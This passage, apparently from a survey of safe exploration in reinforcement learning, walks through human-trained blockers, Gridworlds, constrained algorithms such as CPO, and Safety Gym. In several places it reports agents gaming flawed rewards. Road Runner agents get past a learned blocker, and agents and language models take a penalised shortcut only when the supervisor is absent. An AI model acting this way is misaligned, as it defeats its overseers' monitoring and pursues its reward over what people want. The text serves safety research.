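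The results on Atari games were mixed. Here every lost life counted as a catastrophe:

| Game | Reward with intrinsic fear | Catastrophes with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher than DQN | About the same rate as DQN |
| Asteroids | Higher than DQN | Fewer than DQN |
| Freeway | Rapid improvement, where DQN scored nothing in the time allowed | Fewer than DQN |

In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, the gain probably comes more from faster learning than from remembering. Lipton and colleagues suspected that the agent had found a way to trade lives for points in Seaquest.

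They also tried showing the catastrophic states to an ordinary DQN more often, which should help if the only problem is that records of those states have become scarce. It did no better than plain DQN. They concluded that the agent needs the notion of a danger zone around the catastrophe, so the scarcity of records may be only part of the explanation.

Saunders and colleagues tested for forgetting more directly in Pong. They took an agent that had mastered the game under supervision and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe. There were two suspects. A3C chooses its actions partly at random, so the attempts might be bad luck. Or the policy itself might keep changing for the worse as training went on. They removed each in turn. The figures are attempts per episode:

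| | Training continues | Training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Actions partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

When the randomness was removed but training continued, the rate rose to about one attempt in 13 episodes. Stopping the training lowered it. While the agent was still learning, the probability that its policy assigned to a catastrophic action repeatedly swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

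This is good evidence that continued training causes the relapses. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because stopping training prevents every kind of drift, whether from missing records or from unstable updates. Based on the table, stopping training also seems an easy precaution for an agent that has finished learning, but it doesn't help one that has to keep adapting.

Later work found a similar problem in agents of that second kind. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks, such as working a tap and pressing a button, while it had to avoid tipping a nearby coffee mug. They used CPO, an algorithm from 2017 that treats safety as a constraint. When the task changed from the tap to the button, violations jumped, although the rule about the mug was the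 same. This could simply reflect an unfamiliar task, but violations jumped again when the button task returned, which Coursey and colleagues read as forgetting. Their own method, which resists changes to the weights that mattered in earlier tasks and subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, avoided the jumps. However, it succeeded at only 14% of its tasks on average, against 85% for CPO, so it may have avoided them partly because the arm did less and had fewer chances to tip the mug.

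### Blocking, and what it costs in human time

An agent that may forget at any moment needs protection that doesn't depend on its memory. The main method that Saunders and colleagues tested takes the decision out of the agent's hands:

1. For 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent chooses a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
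2. A separate network, the blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set it to block whenever in doubt, because a needless block does less harm than a missed catastrophe.
3. The blocker takes over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, at normal speed, and never stops watching.

Two of the researchers monitored the agent themselves. They had chosen catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, which made monitoring easier than it would be with a heavy vehicle or a gas turbine.

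In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents had no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because its scoring had a flaw that agents were already known to exploit. A character that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where points come more easily than on Level 2. The scoring could therefore reward the agent for deaths that the blocker missed. An early version of the blocker worked for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, in a position that looked unlike the blocker's training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

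The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. With the new blocker, agents died at a rate of 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for agents without oversight. This was a fiftyfold improvement, but it would still mean about 1,000 deaths over 10 million frames. The flawed score was a major cause of the deaths. A blocker can restrain an agent whose reward favours the harm, but the agent will keep searching for gaps as long as it explores.

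Saunders and colleagues were frank that the method would not scale. They estimated the human time C as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes that the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must sit through for each of them. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours.

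The safer the agent, the longer a person has to watch it to train a reliable blocker. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that already made so few attempts, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. They estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges.

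They suggested, but had not tried, several ways to cut the time, such as using an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, or calling the person back only when the agent approaches somewhere new. Abel and colleagues had foreseen the problem in January 2017 and, partly for that reason, had used a program instead of a person.

### A standard test for safe exploration

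Each of these experiments had its own hazards and its own way of counting. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) came closer to the common set of toy environments that Amodei and colleagues had asked for. It covers eight safety problems, each in a grid of at most ten by ten squares.

The safe exploration environment is an island where a robot has to reach a goal without stepping into the water, which breaks it and ends the episode. The robot gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses a point per step. At every step it also receives its distance to the nearest water, and it is meant to keep that distance above zero at all times, "even during learning". This is much stricter than a limit on average cost, because entering the water even once during training is a failure.

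Leike and colleagues trained two model-free agents, A2C (a close relative of A3C) and Rainbow (an improved DQN), for a million steps each. They ran each agent with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so each run had at least 10,000 episodes, and 100 accidents would be at most 1% of them. That is a decent record for a program, but the same 100 accidents would wreck 100 real robots.

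This result is the period's clearest example of unsafe exploration, because the trained agents did what their designers wanted and the harm occurred while they were learning. It was also almost inevitable because, as Leike and colleagues pointed out, neither algorithm could use the distance signal as a constraint, so the agents ignored it.

Other environments in the set test how agents behave when the reward omits a harm. For these, the researchers kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what they actually wanted. In one environment, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. The reward covers only reaching the goal, while the hidden score also deducts 10 points for the trapped box. In another, the hidden score deducts 30 points for crossing a certain square, but the reward includes that penalty only when a supervisor is present.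 Both agents trapped the box, and both crossed the square when the supervisor was away. Because they had learned the rewards they were given, a better learner would have done the same.

Leike and colleagues argued that this second group, in which the reward itself is faulty, deserves more attention. An agent that falls into water loses reward and so has a reason to improve, whereas a faulty reward gives an agent no reason to correct the fault. Their argument is right about the finished policy but less reassuring about training, because these agents fell into the water while learning to avoid it.

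Recent results with language models support this distinction. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the same environments to four language models from 2025, with no training on the tasks and no explanation of the rules. All four came close to the top score on the island, presumably because they had already learned from text that water is dangerous to a traveller on foot. On the supervisor task, all four took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. One of them, GPT-5-mini, earned a visible reward of 28 but a hidden score of only 13.

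Smaller language models initially scored near the bottom on the island task, and training did not reliably help. When Çağatan and Zhao trained them on it with reinforcement learning, the models often learned to head straight for the water. They seem to have treated the water as the goal, because reaching either one ends the episode, and ending it quickly loses fewer points than wandering for a long time.

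The hidden score also has a weakness as a measure of safety. It adds task success and harm avoidance into a single number, which doesn't show how much harm an agent did. An agent that stands still is safe in these worlds, yet it may score lower than one that does damage on the way to the goal.

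## Constraints in place of penalties: the algorithms of 2015 to 2018

A penalty for harm can fail even if the agent never forgets it. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The fast route crosses a danger zone and has a return of 10 and an episode cost of 40. The slow route avoids the zone and has a return of 6 and a cost of 0. The cost limit is 25.

The robot can take the fast route in only some episodes. If it does so with probability p, its expected cost is 40p, which stays within the limit as long as p is at most 0.625. The best allowed policy therefore takes the fast route 62.5% of the time, for an expected return of 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 6 = 8.5. On average, five out of eight episodes then exceed the limit, with a cost of 40.

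Suppose the designer subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward for each unit of cost. The fast route then scores 10 − 40λ and the slow route scores 6. With λ below 0.1, the robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. With λ above 0.1, it always takes the slow route, which is safe but earns 2.5 less than the limit allows. At exactly 0.1, both routes and every mixture of them score the same, so no fixed penalty singles out the best allowed policy, which takes the fast route 62.5% of the time.

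Penalties work better when there are options in between. If a third route had a return of 8.5 and a cost of 20, any λ between 0.075 and 0.125 would select it. But the designer would have to find that range, which depends on the scale of the rewards. If someone doubled every reward, the limit of 25 would mean the same as before, but the range would move to between 0.15 and 0.25, and a λ of 0.1 would select the fast route instead of the middle one.

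### Learning the penalty

A Lagrangian method leaves the penalty to the algorithm. A person sets only the limit d, and the algorithm searches for a penalty under which the policy meets it. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost. The problem is then:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)\Big]$$

The penalty λ is now called the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy's cost exceeds d, a large enough λ makes its score as low as one could want, so only policies within the limit can hold up against every λ. Optimisation textbooks call the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable, and so these methods also go by the name "primal-dual". A typical one runs in a loop:

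1. The agent runs its current policy for some episodes and records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm improves the policy a little, using r − λc as the reward at each step.
3. The algorithm compares the average episode cost Ĵ_C with the limit and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

Here η is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

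In the two-route example, suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.001, and the robot always finds the best route for the current penalty. It starts on the fast route, where the cost is 15 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.015 per round and reaches 0.105 after seven rounds. The robot then switches to the slow route, where the cost is 25 under the limit, so λ falls to 0.08 and the robot switches back.

From then on λ hovers around 0.1, so its rises and falls must cancel out. If f is the share of rounds on the fast route, then 15f = 25(1 − f), which gives f = 0.625. The method finds the right mixture, but only as an average over many rounds of training. In any single round the robot follows one route, and its policy breaks the limit whenever it takes the fast one.

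A neural network usually changes more gradually than this robot and may settle on a mixture. λ still lags, though, because it responds only to costs the agent has already incurred. A larger η would shorten the seven rounds at the start but make λ swing further afterwards.

Multipliers are much older than deep learning, and Geibel and Wysotzki's search for the right weight on risk was a similar method. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) extended the multiplier method to two kinds of limit that are stricter than a limit on average cost. One caps the probability that an episode's cost reaches a given threshold. The other caps the tail cost, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%.

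In the earlier example, the steady policy has a cost of 10 in every episode, and the erratic one has a cost of 200 in one episode out of 20. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes is 10 under the steady policy and 100 under the erratic one, so a tail-cost limit of 25 would rule out the erratic policy.

To compute the tail cost from samples, Chow and colleagues used a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev. For a random episode cost Z and a confidence level α, which is 0.9 for the worst 10%:

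$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best ν is the cost at which the worst 10% begins, and the algorithm has to learn it along with the policy and the multiplier λ. The threshold ν adapts fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so that each can adjust while the slower ones are nearly constant. The policy's input also has to include the cost so far in the episode, because the right action may depend on it.

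Chow and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change improves. The proof concerns the limit as the number of updates goes to infinity. It doesn't cover the policies the agent uses during training, which are the ones that cause damage when a physical robot is learning.

### A learned penalty on six robots

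*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) applied the method to deep reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, RCPO, builds on actor-critic methods, which train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the discounted return that will follow. The critic makes learning more efficient, but it requires a discounted sum of per-step values. A limit on average motor torque, for example, doesn't have that form.

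Tessler and colleagues got around this by using two measures of cost. They trained the actor and critic on the discounted sum of r − λc, but updated the multiplier λ using the actual constraint, measured over whole episodes. They proved that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit if every local minimum of the discounted cost is itself within the limit. This condition is plausible for torque, because a robot can always relax its motors, but it would be harder to justify for a robot that can get stuck in mediocre behavior. Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the final policy meets the limit, and that policy may still earn a poor return.

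They compared RCPO with fixed penalties on six simulated robots, each of which had to move while keeping its average torque below 25%. The purpose was to make the motors last longer, so the "harm" was wear and not an accident. Each cell gives torque and then reward:

| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
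| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A penalty that works for one robot is a poor guide to what will work for another. With the same penalty of λ = 0.1, the ant kept most of its reward and used far less torque, the cheetah earned nothing, and the swimmer lost most of its reward and still exceeded the limit.

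RCPO's results on the six robots were mixed. It met the 25% torque limit on three and narrowly missed it on the other three. On the ant, it used far less torque than allowed and did about as well as a fixed penalty of 0.1. On Walker2d, the agent without any penalty already stayed under the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's reward. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged Walker2d as an exception. The swimmer and the cheetah are the best evidence for a learned penalty, because there the agents with fixed penalties either broke the limit or earned almost no reward.

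### Constrained Policy Optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) objected that a Lagrangian method is meant to produce a safe policy only at the end of training. A robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory could injure someone long before then. They wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit, or close to it.

Their algorithm, CPO, extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an unconstrained algorithm from 2015. An agent can use data from its current policy, π_k, to estimate how well a slightly different policy would perform. The estimate gets worse as the policies diverge, because the new policy will reach states that the old one rarely reached. TRPO therefore allows only new policies whose action probabilities are close to those of π_k. These policies make up the *trust region*. TRPO measures closeness by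 the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, D̄_KL, which can be no larger than a small number δ.

CPO adds the cost limit to each of these updates:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

A(s, a) is the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more return to expect from it than from the old policy's usual behaviour in that state. A_C is the same quantity for cost. Both averages use the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would choose there. The left-hand side of the first constraint therefore estimates the new policy's cost from the old policy's data.

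A neural network has thousands of parameters, and solving this problem exactly for each update would take too long. CPO therefore linearises it. If the parameters change by a vector Δ, the predicted change in cost is b·Δ, where b is the gradient of the cost, and the predicted change in return is g·Δ. The trust region becomes an ellipsoid, ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ, where the matrix H describes how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behaviour. One update goes as follows:

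1. The agent runs the current policy, and the algorithm estimates g, b, H and the current cost from the recorded episodes.
2. If some step within the trust region brings the predicted cost within d, the algorithm proposes the one with the highest predicted return.
3. If no such step exists, the algorithm proposes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows:

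$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{T}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

4. In either case, the algorithm shortens the proposed step if necessary, until estimates from the recorded episodes satisfy the constraints without the straight-line approximation.

With a limit of 25, a policy whose cost is 22 can take any step in the trust region that raises the predicted cost by at most 3. Suppose instead that the cost is 40 and one step can lower it by at most 5. No single step reaches 25, so CPO has to take two recovery steps, to 35 and then 30, before an ordinary update is possible.

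CPO also has a multiplier, but it calculates a new one for every update instead of adjusting the last one. This removes the slow build-up that kept the two-route robot on the fast route for seven rounds. The trust region still limits how quickly a policy that is already unsafe can improve.

Because all of these steps involve estimates, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin, which they called *cost shaping*. A second network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. The algorithm adds this probability to the cost and applies the limit to the total. The agent therefore incurs cost for approaching danger as well as for being in it, much as in Lipton and colleagues' fear model. Since the total is never less than the true cost, a policy that keeps the total within d also keeps the true cost within d.

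### What the guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues described CPO as having "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The guarantee is an upper bound on the cost of the next policy:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The second term is how far the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit.

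With δ = 0.01, the value used in CPO's experiments, and with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the allowed excess is √0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01², or about 1,400. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the discounted sum can never exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100, so a policy that spent every step of every episode in a danger zone would easily satisfy this bound. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the bound looser still, with an allowed excess of about 5,600 and a maximum possible sum of 200.

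The value of ε may be much smaller than 1, especially when the new policy is close to the old one. But to keep the excess to one unit at γ = 0.99, ε would have to be below about 0.0007. Nobody could verify this from data, because ε is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited. Smaller updates would also tighten the bound, but if ε stayed at 1, δ would have to be about five billionths. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) derived the same bound for their own algorithm and called the worst case tolerable if the step size is small. This is true, but the steps used in practice are far too large to make the worst case tolerable.

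CPO's bound applies to the exact solution of its update, but the working algorithm solves a linearised version with estimates from a limited number of episodes. The bound also assumes that a solution exists. As Yang and colleagues pointed out, the problem can become infeasible once the current policy breaks the limit. CPO then uses a recovery step, which has no bound. Yang and colleagues' own algorithm first improves the reward and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the estimated limit. It has a bound for policies that start out unsafe, but this bound gets looser as the violation grows.

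Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first policy was. This update penalises any change in behaviour, and when γ is close to 1 the penalty is so large that the agent would hardly learn. They replaced the penalty with a trust region, which allows larger steps but loses the strict guarantee.

The "near-constraint satisfaction" guarantee helps justify CPO's design. It shows that the excess cost shrinks as the steps get smaller, and it explains why limiting the change in behaviour should also limit the change in cost. But the number it gives at these settings is no use to a safety engineer, so experiments are needed to show whether CPO stays near its limit.

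### Circle and Gather

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay within a narrower strip. No walls mark the strip, and each step outside it incurs a cost of 1. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. Achiam and colleagues trained every combination of agent and task except the humanoid in Gather, with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the others. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather to 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle.

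The comparison included TRPO, which ignores cost, to check that the limits mattered. TRPO exceeded the limits, so the most rewarding behaviour in these tasks was unsafe.

CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five settings and kept it there, and with the point mass it followed the limit almost exactly. It was compared with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region updates, so the main difference was how each algorithm set the multiplier. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end, but it often over- or under-corrected first.

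The clearest case was the ant in Circle. For about 350 rounds of training, the ant moved too little to leave the strip much, and its cost stayed roughly within the limit. When it learned to run, its cost jumped, because the penalty that had been enough for a slow ant was far too small for a fast one and the multiplier took time to increase. Starting with a high multiplier did not solve this. At a starting value of 1,000, the point mass stayed within its limits but could lose much of its return. Achiam and colleagues also expected a high starting value only to postpone the problem, since the multiplier would fall while the agent stayed within the limit and could be too low again when the agent learned something new.

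With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant pursued the reward and accumulated huge costs, while with a penalty of 5 it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. This resembles the jump at λ = 0.1 in the two-route example. The learning process may also have contributed, since an agent that faces a heavy penalty from the start may never learn to run inside the strip.

These results support CPO's main claim far better than the bound does. However, the main comparison measured the cost with the safety margin from cost shaping included, except for the point mass in Gather, where CPO did not use the margin. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit even without the margin, and adding it corrected almost all of the remaining error.

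The limit also applied to discounted cost, so later violations counted less. The ant's episodes in Circle lasted 500 steps, and with γ = 0.995 an unsafe step at the end counted about a twelfth as much as one at the start. An ant that stayed inside the strip for 405 steps and spent the last 95 outside would have a discounted cost of just under 10, which was within its limit.

The researchers who designed CPO also designed its tests. Two years later, CPO did much worse on Safety Gym, in a comparison that Achiam, one of those researchers, helped run.

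### Correcting single actions

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) considers machines such as the cooling system of a data centre, where the temperature must stay below a threshold at every moment, including while the agent learns. The paper rules out CPO for this purpose because CPO keeps costs within limits only in expectation, that is, on average.

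Their method puts a *safety layer* between the policy and the machine. It requires a measurable quantity c̄(s), such as a temperature or a position, that must not exceed a threshold C. Before the main training, a small neural network learns how an action a will change this quantity over one step:

$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^{T}a$$

The network produces g(s), the sensitivity of the quantity to each part of the action. During training, the policy proposes an action μ(s). If the model predicts that the action is safe, the layer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the layer makes the smallest correction that brings the prediction back to the threshold:

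$$a^{*} = \mu(s) - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar{c}(s) + g(s)^{T}\mu(s) - C}{g(s)^{T}g(s)}\right) g(s)$$

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the threshold is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball by 0.1 before the next decision. The policy proposes a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. The predicted excess is 0.05, and dividing it by 0.1² gives 5. The corrected velocity is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9. The formula handles one threshold at a time. Dalal and colleagues considered this reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is close enough to matter.

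The researchers tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball that follows a target and two with a spaceship that must reach a target without touching the walls. Across 10 seeds per task, agents with the safety layer never broke a constraint in the test episodes that followed each training episode. Agents that instead received a penalty near the boundaries ended a significant share of their episodes in a violation, at all six penalty-zone widths tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because touching a wall ended the episode and the other agents seldom got far enough to find the reward.

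Zero violations is a much stronger result than a cost near a limit, but it depends on knowledge gained before training. To fit the model, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early if the agent broke a constraint. The count excludes any violations in this phase. They expected that on a real machine, a backup controller would take over whenever the system crossed a cautious threshold, keeping data collection within safe operating limits.

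The model also predicts only one step ahead. That was enough for a ball or a slow spaceship, with a small margin at the walls to allow for inertia. It would not be enough for the gas turbine of Hans and colleagues, where damage could become unavoidable several steps before it occurred. A one-step model would predict the violation too late to prevent it, unless the threshold left a very wide margin.

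### A budget for every state

Could an agent check each action separately and still take account of the whole episode? Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. In this setting, a Lyapunov function L works like a budget. It assigns to each state x an amount of cost that the agent may still incur from there, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

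$$L(x_0) \le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad c(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[L(x')\big] \le L(x)\ \text{ for every state } x$$

The budget at the starting state, L(x₀), must not exceed the limit d. In every state before the end, the cost now plus the expected budget in the next state must not exceed the current budget. If a policy meets the second condition everywhere, its expected total cost can't exceed L(x₀), and so can't exceed d. This turns the limit on the whole episode into a separate condition on each state, which an algorithm can check when it chooses an action.

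The hard part is finding a suitable L. Chow and colleagues started from a policy that already meets the limit and divided the unused part of the limit across the steps of an episode. Suppose the limit is 5, the safe policy has an expected cost of 1, and its episodes last 40 steps on average. The unused 4 units come to 0.1 per step. In each state, the new policy may choose actions that use up to 0.1 more of the budget than the old policy's actions would. The next update starts from this new policy, and the algorithm recalculates the budget. With exact calculations, every policy in this sequence meets the limit. However, a safe policy that is far from the best one may leave so little of the limit unused that the sequence never reaches the best policy.

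They tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid, where a vehicle had to reach a destination and each step on an obstacle counted as 1 toward the safety limit. The agents that learned from experience started with a randomised policy and used neural networks, so the exact guarantee did not apply. But once an agent found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe too. Agents that used the Lagrangian approach were more likely to break the limit during training and often earned less reward, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier.

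By 2020, the same group had extended the method to continuous actions, such as a robot's speed and turning rate. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, describes two versions. One adjusts the policy's parameters so that it meets the budget conditions on average over the visited states. Chow and colleagues showed that CPO, without its final shortening of the step, is a special case of this version. The other uses a safety layer like that of Dalal and colleagues but replaces the one-step prediction with the Lyapunov condition, so that the correction reflects costs later in the episode. They stated that neither version has a provable guarantee once neural networks estimate the quantities involved.

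Chow and colleagues trained a simulated robot to drive to a goal with a limit of 100 on the total energy of its collisions. They preferred a limit on the total to a rule for every step because it let the robot brush lightly against a wall while discouraging it from ramming anything. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal more often than the Lagrangian method, but all the algorithms finished training with an average total collision energy above the limit. The researchers suggested that the limit might have been too strict.

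One of the trained policies then drove a real 150-kilogram robot 500 metres through an office in 60 short trips. The robot avoided furniture and people, and several times it stopped when it could not find a clear path. This is encouraging evidence about the finished policy, but it does not show that learning on a real robot would be safe, because the policy was trained in a simulator, where collisions damaged nothing.

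## Safety Gym and the episode cost limit, 2019

By 2018, each research group was testing its algorithm on its own tasks. Achiam and colleagues used a circle with an unmarked strip, Dalal and colleagues a ball and a spaceship, and Chow and colleagues a grid with obstacles. When a new method did well, it was hard to tell whether the method was better or the task was easier. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in November 2019 to give everyone the same tasks. In 2015, García and Fernández had doubted that a common test was possible while researchers defined risk so differently. Ray and colleagues therefore first argued for a definition, then built the test on it.

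Of the three authors, Achiam had been first author of the CPO paper, and Amodei had been first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had called for environments of this sort. The proposal therefore came partly from people who already favoured constraints. However, they published results in which CPO performed poorly, which is a reason to trust their experiments.

### The case for constraints

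Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task, and that a constraint is the natural way to do it. They did not recommend a particular algorithm.

The Safety Gym paper appealed to the practice of safety engineers, who look for hazards (circumstances that lead to harm) and keep the system away from them. Limiting how often a robot enters such circumstances roughly matches this practice. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later called the connection only partial. Engineers in the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries also analyse hazards early, weigh the severity and frequency of possible incidents, and treat safety as a property of the whole system. A count of unsafe steps measures frequency but not severity.

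The main alternative was a fixed penalty. Ray and colleagues objected, as Geibel and Wysotzki had, that a designer can't tell in advance how safely an agent will behave under a given penalty. They added that a fixed penalty doesn't keep the agent within any limit while it learns. OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may gain by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, a person chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

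This handles the choice of penalty much better than it handles safety during training, because the algorithm raises the penalty only after the car has had too many collisions. Ray and colleagues wrote that constraints solve both problems, provided that the agent also satisfies them while it explores. Meeting that condition is the hard part, and formulating the problem with a constraint does not ensure it.

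They also rejected safety measures based only on the return from one fixed reward function, such as steady improvement in the return, a cap on its variance or a minimum level for it. They argued that such measures don't separate how well an agent does its task from how much harm it does. García and Fernández had similarly criticized constraints on the return or its variance. The objection is convincing because, if the reward leaves out the danger zones, a robot that drives through them in every episode can still have a high, steady and improving return.

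"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" accepts reversibility, the idea behind Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover, as a good rule of thumb for some robots, but objects that it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, it would stop a factory robot from gluing two parts together, because the robot can't undo that. Reversibility also misses harm that doesn't stop the robot from carrying on, since a robot that hits a person can usually drive back to where it started.

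A designer could also treat harm as a second quantity to minimise, without setting a limit. Ray and colleagues preferred a limit because they thought safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for wear on a motor but much less so for collisions with people, because ten collisions are better than twenty even if the limit is twenty.

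Ray and colleagues saw unsafe trial-and-error learning as an urgent problem because they expected training to shift from simulators to the real world, since people and very complex systems are hard to simulate. They acknowledged that better ways of transferring policies out of simulators might reduce the problem. Their examples extended beyond robots to power grids, systems that answer questions about medical emergencies, and recommender systems that might show people extremist content. Some robots, such as the humanoid and drone of Mestres and colleagues, still trained entirely in simulation in 2026.

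### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as its users intend, objected that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to a cost function. People often write reward functions that look correct but produce bad behaviour, and they can make the same mistakes in the cost function that constrained reinforcement learning also requires. Many of these researchers hoped to avoid hand-written specifications and learn people's wishes from data, for example by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer.

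Ray and colleagues replied that the two approaches are compatible, because a method that learns a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. They also conjectured that the separation would make learning easier. An algorithm designed for a specification made up of things to do and things not to do can search a narrower set of possibilities and may need less data. Prohibitions should also carry over between tasks better than goals do. A reward function for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost function that penalizes hitting a human applies to both tasks.

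Ray and colleagues did not test these conjectures, and all the costs in Safety Gym are hand-written. The argument about transfer seems right for simple prohibitions. However, the agent may stop obeying a prohibition when its task changes, even if the cost function is still correct. Ray and colleagues listed this as a problem for future research, and Coursey and colleagues observed it in 2026 with their robot arm and the coffee mug.

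The reply also does not answer the main objection, since a learned cost function can miss a harm just as a hand-written one can. In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's Goal task, a vase stands among the danger zones, and the robot can hit it without any cost. The designers left the vase out of the cost function on purpose, but the cost signal would have been the same if they had forgotten it. An agent that broke the vase in every episode could still have had a perfect safety score.

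By 2021, Achiam was making a similar point about medical advice, one of the examples from 2019. Achiam wrote that even the best constrained algorithm will not enable a system to give reliably correct medical advice unless someone has first put together correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

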